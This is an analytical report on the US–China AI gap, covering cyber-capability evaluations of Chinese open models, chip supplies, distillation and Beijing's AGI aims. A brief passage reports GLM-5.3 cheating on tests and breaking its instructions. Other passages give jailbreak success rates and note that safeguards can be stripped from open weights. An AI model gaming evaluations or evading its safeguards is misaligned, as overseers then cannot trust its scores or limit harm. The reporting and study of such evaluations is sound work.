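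British and American testers jointly assessed Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for intermediate steps. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target.

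| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the 32-step network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76 per cent average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. UK AISI and CAISI warned that their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error because it rested on ExploitBench alone. The test also covered only 41 flaws, and a model that could fully exploit 7 per cent of such flaws would still fail on all 41 about one time in 20. K3's zero therefore does not prove that it could never fully exploit one, but chance cannot explain the difference between zero and 20. K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts,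 so it could sometimes take over a small and poorly defended network without human help. The two strongest American models succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

In July, AISI cautioned that its gap estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two American models had made in April. By December, one open model had made such a jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with better security, though neither completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held while the models anyone can download had become better at hacking.

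Simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones because nobody is defending them, but an Epoch study used real software. Firefox's developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update, so an attacker can study a fix to learn what was broken. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

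For hacking, then, the "now" reading of the China claim is true, because Chinese labs have built models with a dangerous capability and given them away. The evidence on biology is weaker. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 per cent. Such a model could help someone make a pathogen, but the test does not measure whether a person using it would succeed in a laboratory.

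### Safeguards and political bias

Reports on Chinese models often discuss what a model can do, what it refuses to do and what it says about Chinese politics together, but these are separate properties. Evading questions about Tiananmen Square, for example, doesn't make a model better at hacking. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of several DeepSeek models grouped their lower scores, security weaknesses and censorship under the heading "shortcomings and risks".

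Testers have repeatedly found weak safeguards. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak (wording that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse), compared with 8 per cent for American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American test.

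Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think its models are safer, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the half of the experiment that tested it.

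CAISI found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models it had tested. But NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, adds that users who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong they are. A refusal rate is therefore better evidence of how much effort a lab put into safety than of how much harm its open model could do. Publishing the weights matters more for harm, because the lab can't take them back. Z.ai waited two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights so that security partners could test the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

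Other tests have also found political bias. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found that it censored heavily in Chinese but little in English. One would expect that difference if its developer, Moonshot, was following Chinese rules on what domestic users may read. The censorship matters to people who rely on the model for news or history, but it is almost no evidence about whether Moonshot would build a dangerous capability during an American pause.

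Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, runs a public risk-monitoring platform that tests Chinese and Western models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and for loss of control. It scores ability and safety separately, then combines them into a risk index. A rise in the index can mean that a model has become more capable, less safe or both, and only the separate scores show which. The platform is useful partly because American officials did not choose its tests.

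### How people read DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's "Sputnik moment", and Donald Trump called it a wake-up call. Much of the shock came from news reports that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model on which R1 was based, not the research, the failed experiments or the chips.

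Later measurements were less dramatic. Raschka's method puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release, counting from the day OpenAI released an early version of o1. DeepSeek responded to the new technique faster than many American companies did, but the lag was longer than that of Kimi K3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI found later in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than American ones and performed worse, the opposite of what had frightened investors. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, from August 2026, describes R1 as a model that few people used.

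Kimi K3 caused similar alarm, with better reason. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* called it "a true frontier model" and contrasted it with R1, saying that DeepSeek had been quick to adopt one new idea, while Moonshot had improved everything at once, including its data, training methods and model size. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's main index. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, said American AI policy was at a crossroads. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Dean Ball of OpenAI warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

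Some of the early excitement about Moonshot's K3 came from the company's own figures. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish, so this count probably overstates K3's performance. Even so, K3 lost to Fable 5, the best American model, on about two-thirds of these benchmarks.

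A week after the release, the joint government test showed K3 far behind in hacking. The contrast with its general scores puzzled people, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might explain it. The general rankings alone would have led readers to overestimate how dangerous K3 was. The government test alone would have reassured them over the summer, but K3's successor then matched an American model from June on AISI's new networks. By 30 October, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and has long defended open models, had published *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of serious security flaws called "Black October". Closed models could also lead to a surge of newly discovered flaws, so it is not clear evidence about Kimi or GLM.

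People inferred too much from R1's quality and low price. They made the opposite mistake with K3, where the correction to the first reaction was accurate but went out of date within months.

### What distorts the scores

Labs can train their models on benchmark questions, by accident or on purpose, and the scores then overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar problems. If Chinese labs have done this more than American ones, their models should trail further on tests that are hard to prepare for, and there is some evidence that they do. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis from May 2026, pointed out that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored below an American model from July 2025 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The reader also cited METR, a group that measures how long a task AI models can complete. METR rated Kimi K2, tested in November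 2025, about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, whereas Epoch AI had estimated an average gap of three months on its general index. Chinese models may also trail further on these tests because their developers concentrated on the skills that popular benchmarks reward.

A benchmark also can't show how much better one model is than another once both score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how this hid the difference between two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, until researchers released harder tests. When a test is too easy for the leading model, the models behind it look closer than they are. SemiAnalysis found that the simple multiple-choice questions that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 are of no use for the models of 2026, so a single set of benchmarks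 cannot track the gap across those years.

Models also sometimes cheat on tests, which inflates their scores for hacking skill. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed in multistage attacks but break its instructions in other tests. But a model's readiness to ignore its instructions is itself a danger.

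Many of the tests come from people with a stake in the result. CAISI, which now calls itself CAISSI, is a US government body. By its own description, its mission includes work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. That gives it some reason to favour American models. The Chinese editors who introduced the CNAS report on Huxiu told readers to treat it critically, as a product of American strategic thinking, and Chinese state media have the opposite interest when they report a gap of 3 per cent. CAISI and AISI agree that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is reassuring, although the two institutes work closely together. Interests can also differ within one country. An American official who wants money for AI might prefer a frighteningly high Chinese score, while one defending the government's record might prefer a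 low one.

All these comparisons leave out models that labs have not released. If American labs kept a new model private for four months before selling it, and Chinese labs did so for one month, a three-month gap between public models would mean a six-month gap between the best models that exist. If Chinese labs kept their models private for longer than American labs, the real gap would be shorter than the public one. Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and nobody outside the labs knows how much earlier.

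### Who can test whom

Released Chinese models are often easier to test than American ones. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3, run it thousands of times, strip out its safeguards and publish the results. Z.ai can't stop them or quietly change the copy they are testing. A closed American model runs on its maker's computers, so the maker decides who may test it without safeguards, sets the terms of use, and can alter or withdraw the model at any time.

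Kimi K3 was harder to test while it was closed, as an American model would have been. When UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it, its weights were not yet out, and they ran only a selection of their tests because of how the model was hosted. AISI planned to run its usual comparison on K3 once it could have the weights. The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. An ordinary researcher could not have repeated this, because the public versions have those safeguards on.

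Outsiders can therefore check the ability behind the claim about Chinese labs more thoroughly than many of the abilities that US labs promise to restrain. Lee's Firefox results, for example, would refute any claim by Z.ai that GLM-5.3 was harmless. If a US lab said that its closed model was harmless without its safeguards, most researchers would have to trust the company or a government institute that it had given access. However, Chinese labs could stop releasing their models openly, and outsiders can check only the finished models.

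Tests of finished models also can't show how fast Chinese labs would advance alone. AISI's estimate of the gap fell from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven in mid-2026. Going by the midpoints, Chinese labs gained about two and a half months on the leaders in a little over a year, so they advanced roughly 1.2 times as fast. But they had American models to copy, so r, their independent pace in the pause example, could be far below 1.2. Chinese models would be expected to match American ones a few months later whether r is high or low. If a dangerous ability appeared first in a Chinese model, that would be much better evidence that Chinese labs don't need a leader.

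## What chips, money and copying show

Chinese labs need chips to train models and money to pay for the chips, and outsiders can estimate both. The labs also learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs. If they depend heavily on those outputs, their independent pace, r, is low, and an American pause would slow them down whatever they or their government wanted.

### Counting China's chips

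The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of the H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It ignores differences in memory and software, so it probably overstates how well Chinese chips perform. In the table, the total available to Chinese firms comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Evidence behind it |
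|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips | Just over 5% of the world total | Chip sales |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Indictments and press investigations |
| Available to Chinese firms, including rented chips | 2.7 million | Shipments, smuggling reports, domestic output and cloud use |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | Supplies of memory |
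| Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | Satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures |
| Available to OpenAI | 1.7 million | Electric power that OpenAI disclosed |

These estimates are roughly consistent. Smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the 5 per cent that Chinese companies own openly is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The two add up to nearly 1.8 million, and chips rented abroad could account for much of the remaining 0.9 million in ChinaTalk's total. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated 2.8 million from the work that Chinese companies need chips for, but acknowledged a lot of guesswork and said both totals might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

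Customs records support the same general picture. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their Chinese figures as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems. They left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters because they had too little information.

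China's total AI computing power is therefore somewhat greater than OpenAI's alone. If the Chinese government made its companies pool their chips, one lab could in theory have as much as OpenAI. In practice, the chips are of different makes, spread across many sites and already being used to serve customers.

Huawei is China's largest maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output from the fast memory it could obtain, because that memory is scarcer than processors. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, Epoch estimates that Huawei's output will provide less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's, with an upper bound of 6 per cent. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, the computing power Huawei produces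 could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

Forecasts based on a shortage of a key input have failed before, as when the CIA relied on a supposed Soviet shortage of uranium. Epoch AI has more direct evidence, including a teardown of a Huawei chip that identified its foreign parts. Epoch AI also estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

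The gap between the US and China is about sevenfold, smaller than the roughly 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei. This is because Huawei made only about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Chinese firms also buy, smuggle and rent American ones.

### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many reached China anyway. The first starts from indictments and press reports of missing chips, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of 700,000.

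The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. Epoch AI considered detection rates from 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a 10 per cent rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced other restricted chips to Chinese universities using Chinese government records and trade and company data.

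Individual smuggling cases are hard to settle. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes an audit of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which US law generally allowed. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips had entered mainland China by November 2026, although the US government had allowed their sale since the previous December. Beijing limited those imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, which makes more sense in a long contest than in a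 short race to AGI.

The United States restricted renting on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule may show how much Chinese labs depend on rented computing power. If they lose much of it in 2027 and still keep pace, they need it less than most of these estimates assume. The result will be hard to interpret if they rent elsewhere instead. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the world's commercially rentable stock at about 9 million H100-equivalents, more than three times ChinaTalk's total for China.

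### Money

In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), who studies China at the Brookings Institution, compared Chinese and US spending. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, and Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. These figures are firmer than the estimates of smuggling because they come from company announcements, although companies can change their plans. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

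The Chinese state could make up some of the difference. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years. Per year, that is about a sixth of what the four American companies spend. The 9,800-exaflop target equals roughly 5 to 10 million H100s, depending on the numerical precision it assumes, and Nvidia will ship more than twice that in 2026. Hart's figures are plans reported by a trade news site. Even if the money is spent, it would not quickly produce more chips while memory is scarce.

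The same spending makes restraint expensive for US labs. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres need customers to use them. If the companies paused training, they would still use some of those chips to run existing models, but the next purchase would be harder to justify to investors.

### Copying American models

A lab distils a stronger model by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. This saves much of the cost of working out what good answers look like.

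In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported similar campaigns. Chan says these ran through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. *2028*, an Anthropic policy paper from May 2026, says Chinese labs use thousands of fraudulent accounts and get "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost". It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut.

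Chan accepts that the campaigns are serious but says they do not fully explain the progress of Chinese labs. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese labs publish new methods that American researchers recognise as real advances. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise calls distillation "likely only a partial factor", which is a judgement based on published research rather than a measurement.

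Counts of accounts and questions can't settle the dispute because they don't show how much a lab learned from what it took. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results. The American companies hold the records of who asked what, while the Chinese labs know what they trained on, so neither side can easily check the other.

Gains in hacking ability are a small piece of indirect evidence against the view that Chinese labs depend on distillation. Two models' hacking ability jumped in April 2026, and Anthropic released one of them, Mythos Preview, only to selected partners. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro made a similar jump by the autumn, though Moonshot presumably had no access to Mythos Preview's outputs. But other strong American models went on sale in between, and Moonshot could have learned from those.

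Distillation is only one way Chinese labs follow American ones. They also use American models as research tools and learn from each release which methods work. An American pause would cut off only some of this help.

| What Chinese labs get from the United States | If US labs stop training new models | If US labs train them but keep them private |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from new models | None | None, unless someone leaks them |
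| Answers and research help from existing models | Continue while the models are on sale | Continue while the models are on sale |
| Proof that a new method works | None | Some, through papers, staff and rumours |
| Chips | Continue, within export controls | Continue, within export controls |

Withholding a model therefore stops direct distillation as effectively as not building it. But the lab keeps advancing, and outsiders have less evidence of what it can do.

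### Doing more with less

Chan describes a Chinese AI industry shaped by limited computing power. Chinese labs often use "mixture of experts" designs, which run only part of a model for each piece of text. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for attention, the process by which a model relates each word to the text before it, and other labs adopted its approach. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' numbers in as few as four bits each. American labs use such methods too, but Chan argues that they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese labs have had little choice.

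Brookings reports that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning, despite "likely" having far less computing power. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese models are no more efficient than US ones, and most claims that they are rest on bad accounting of chips. Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely, and a lab that secretly has twice as many chips as outsiders think is only half as efficient as it looks.

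Anthropic argues that better methods can't replace chips, because finding those methods takes experiments that need computing power. This is a good reason to expect the leader to find more of them. But followers can reuse many of the leader's methods without repeating the failed experiments, so Chinese labs might look efficient while they are behind, then slow down once they had to find new methods themselves.

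It is also unclear how well Chinese labs could manage without American chips. Epoch AI expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, but says they can train on weaker Chinese ones at extra cost. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of its V4 model's training, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that Huawei did not specify whether this included pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from trillions of words and word fragments.

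### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May paper describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States blocks chip smuggling, the rental of chips abroad and the distillation of its models, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, it does not act, and Chinese models trail by only a few months, which leaves democracies with no security advantage from AI. Chinese models also spread around the world because they are cheap.

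The argument is that models improve with computing power, the United States has far more of it, and Chinese labs stay close only through talent, evasion of export controls and distillation. Stopping the evasion and distillation should therefore widen the US lead.

A ratio of computing power can be converted into years behind the leader. If a lab has 1/R of the leader's effective computing power (chips multiplied by improvements in method) and its own grows g-fold a year, it reaches the leader's present level in ln R ÷ ln g years. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Assuming better methods also triple what a chip can do each year, and both countries get them, g is 7.5.

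| US lead in computing power | Delay in months, chips only (g = 2.5) | Delay in months, chips and shared methods (g = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14.4 | 6.5 |
| 6-fold | 23.5 | 10.7 |
| 12-fold | 32.5 | 14.8 |
| 17-fold | 37.1 | 16.9 |

A sixfold American lead should put Chinese models 11 to 23 months behind, but on most tests of general ability they are two to eight months behind. Distillation, efficiency or a greater concentration of Chinese chips in a few labs may explain the difference. American labs may also be holding back better models than the ones outsiders test, which would make the real gap wider and leave less to explain.

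Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement would widen the gap in computing power from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By the arithmetic above, that adds four to nine months. Open models have trailed by an average of four months this year, so the total lead would be eight to 13 months, which barely reaches the bottom of Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. The rest would have to come from ending distillation, or from AI research done by AI, which Anthropic expects to favour whoever has more chips. Anthropic does not estimate either effect separately, so its range is possible but poorly supported.

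Policy may also matter less over time. Rhodium Group expects the gap in 2030 to be threefold or fivefold if Washington is lenient, and from fivefold to 17-fold if it is strict, depending on how many chips China can make. So a fivefold gap is possible under either policy. Chan thinks export controls slow China now but may speed up its chipmaking later, because they persuaded Beijing to build its own supply chain. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. Both can be right, because the controls could have sped up a programme that already existed.

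Anthropic also warns that if Chinese labs are close behind, American labs will feel more pressure to release models without "prudent pre-deployment safety measures". A leading US lab therefore expects competition to weaken restraint, and it estimates that Chinese labs are only several months behind now. The paper recommends policies that would also hurt Anthropic's competitors, but this warning reflects badly on its own industry, which makes it more credible than the paper's other claims.

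### How fast China could go alone

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for r. Suppose US labs stopped, Chinese computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and Chinese labs found no new methods. Their pace would be ln 2.5 ÷ ln 7.5, or 0.45 of the leader's normal pace. If they improved their methods 1.5-fold a year, r would be 0.66. If export controls also limited the growth of their computing power to 1.5-fold a year, r would fall to 0.40. If they matched the present rate of improvement in both computing power and methods, r would be 1.

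In the earlier example of a twelve-month pause, the follower won if r was above 0.5. These values fall on both sides of 0.5, so the evidence on inputs does not show who would win. Chinese progress is unlikely to stop completely, since Chinese labs publish their own methods and have enough chips to continue. They would probably still reach a given capability without a leader to follow, but more slowly.

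Chip policy therefore affects how much the United States would lose by holding back. Rhodium Group points out that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify limits on its speed, the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too. Export controls or a treaty could slow China down. Astral Codex Ten complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules cite the race with China but also want to sell it chips. Those sales would raise r and make it more likely that Chinese labs will press on and succeed, as forecast.

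Estimates of chips and money can at most set an upper limit on the scale of what a lab does. A lab with 81,000 H100-equivalents cannot finish a training run that needs a million of them for months. But it might still build something dangerous by discovering a much better method, or by training a modest model on biological data, without buying enough hardware for anyone to notice. The totals also don't show what a lab intends. Neither OpenAI's electricity use nor Huawei's chip output shows what OpenAI or a Chinese lab would do with a dangerous model.

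The limit also loosens with time. If better methods triple what a chip can do each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years. Many labs in the US, China and other countries could then afford it.

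## What Chinese officials and labs say and do

The number of chips Chinese labs have limits what they could build, but it isn't evidence of what the labs or the government want. Evidence of their aims comes from speeches, plans, rules and the labs' conduct, and these come from many separate bodies. The leaders of the Communist Party set priorities, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into plans, and ministries, provinces and cities spend the money. The armed forces have their own needs, and most leading labs are private companies. A start-up founder's statement that AGI is the goal is therefore weak evidence of what Xi Jinping wants, and a speech by Xi is weak evidence of what DeepSeek will train next.

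### Is China racing to AGI?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that AGI is a central goal for Beijing and traces that goal back to 2017, when a State Council plan included general AI among its research topics. The next year Xi told the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials who lead the Party, that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute devoted to AGI. In 2023 the city published measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and "explore new paths" to AGI. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions, and Shanghai announced its own programme in April 2025.

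The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Many commentators took it as proof that Beijing cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Jamestown argues that the two goals support each other, because useful products bring in money and political support, and advanced research gives China control of the technology.

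That reply is reasonable, since OpenAI also sells chatbots to pay for research. But it makes the theory hard to test. If a plan for AI in factories counts as part of the drive for AGI, it is difficult to imagine a Chinese AI policy that would be evidence against the theory. US intelligence agencies made a similar mistake about Iraq when they took the lack of evidence of weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

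In early 2025, ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic over whether Chinese decision-makers expect AI to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive work within years, and whether they are investing accordingly. The Skeptic won, especially on government policy. After the Politburo mentioned general AI in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round alongside humanoid robots and the metaverse. The projects were to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips each by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China promised much more, 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that money was also for robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing.

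The Believer answered that China lacked big clusters because export controls had deprived it of chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added an estimated one million AI chips in 2024, enough for several large clusters, but had spread them over many small sites. The Skeptic argued that someone convinced AGI was near would have concentrated them. This is a good argument about the government's priorities in 2024, though scattered chips could also reflect poor coordination between provinces and companies that all wanted their own chips.

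Brookings likewise finds that Chinese companies talk less about AGI as a turning point in history and compete more on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. Its examples include driverless taxis, humanoid robots and phones that can order food by operating apps. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a race powerful but misleading and says that US companies are the ones racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traced the story mainly to American speakers, also sees little evidence that China has joined a race to superintelligence.

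Brookings also says that Chinese labs are rushing to build world-class general models. Such models can acquire dangerous skills whether or not their makers believe in AGI.

### The same Chinese words, read two ways

Part of the disagreement is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. It is often unclear from context which meaning a speaker intends.

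| Text | Chinese wording | Read as a drive for AGI | What the wording supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | 强泛化能力 | AI with general intelligence | "Strong generalisation ability", an ordinary term for coping with unfamiliar data |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 重视通用人工智能发展 | Top leaders want AGI | "Attach importance to" developing AGI or general-purpose AI |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | 占领先机、赢得优势 | "Seize the decisive opportunity" | "Seize the initiative and win an advantage", without the word "decisive" |
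| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | 通用大模型和行业专用大模型 | AGI in national industrial strategy | "General large models and industry-specific large models" |
| AI+ plan, August 2025 | 智能经济、智能社会 | Targets linked to AGI | "Intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

The industry ministry's wording is the clearest case. It contrasts general models with models for particular industries, so "general" there means usable across many industries. None of the phrases that Jamestown quotes from the AI+ plan contains the Chinese term for AGI. The plan's best-known targets are for adoption, so China could meet them with models no better than those of 2025. The targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

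The 2023 Politburo statement is more ambiguous. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that everyone was discussing human-level AI just after ChatGPT appeared, so the leaders must have had it in mind. The Skeptic replies that an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, soon explained the term by contrasting specialised AI with AI that can do many tasks, and said general AI was at an early stage. The Politburo's sentence also called for attention to preventing risks, but some people quote only the first half.

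Xi's remarks in April 2025 also partly support both sides. He called for breakthroughs in basic theory and for hardware and software that China controls. But he told officials to emphasise practical applications (突出应用导向), a phrase that Jamestown's account does not include. He said AI brought unprecedented risks and that China should build systems to monitor them and respond to emergencies.

The local programmes have the same mixture of aims. Beijing's institute is devoted to AGI, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build agents with a person's core mental abilities. But the contests in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were officially "innovation application" competitions, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic found that the details of several local plans emphasised health care, government services and self-driving cars. Provinces also compete for investment, so local officials may name a programme after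 a fashionable national priority only because they know Beijing favours it.

Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, reads the AI+ plan as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life, and notes that it covers AI-assisted discovery and automated research and engineering. An official who wanted only better laboratories could therefore end up funding tools that speed up AI research itself.

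The published texts show that China's leaders want the country to be strong in AI, depend less on foreign technology and use AI widely. They do not show a crash programme for AGI. China could have a secret one, just as the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but a secret AGI programme would have to draw on the same limited supply of chips and engineers as everyone else.

### What the companies want

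Several Chinese founders have been explicit about AGI. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI". Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), has said the company researches superintelligence and how to keep it under control, with the aim of leading the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, saying that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. He used the English abbreviations AGI and ASI, so the translation is not in doubt.

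Wu has also given a commercial reason for pursuing AGI. He expects it to be able to do more than 80 per cent of what people can do, and he points out that wages make up about half of the world's economic output, so whoever sells AGI would have the largest industry in the world. An American pause would not remove this motive, and a company that wants to sell labour-saving AI to factories and offices might even see the pause as a chance to win customers. But wanting to sell such AI gives a company no reason to build a model that is good at designing pathogens.

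Other Chinese executives were less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu said that the best AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. The start-up 01.AI had pulled back from building its own foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on. Investors were divided. Allen Zhu, a prominent venture capitalist, had called believers in AGI delusional, but after DeepSeek's success in 2025 he said it was almost making him believe in AGI.

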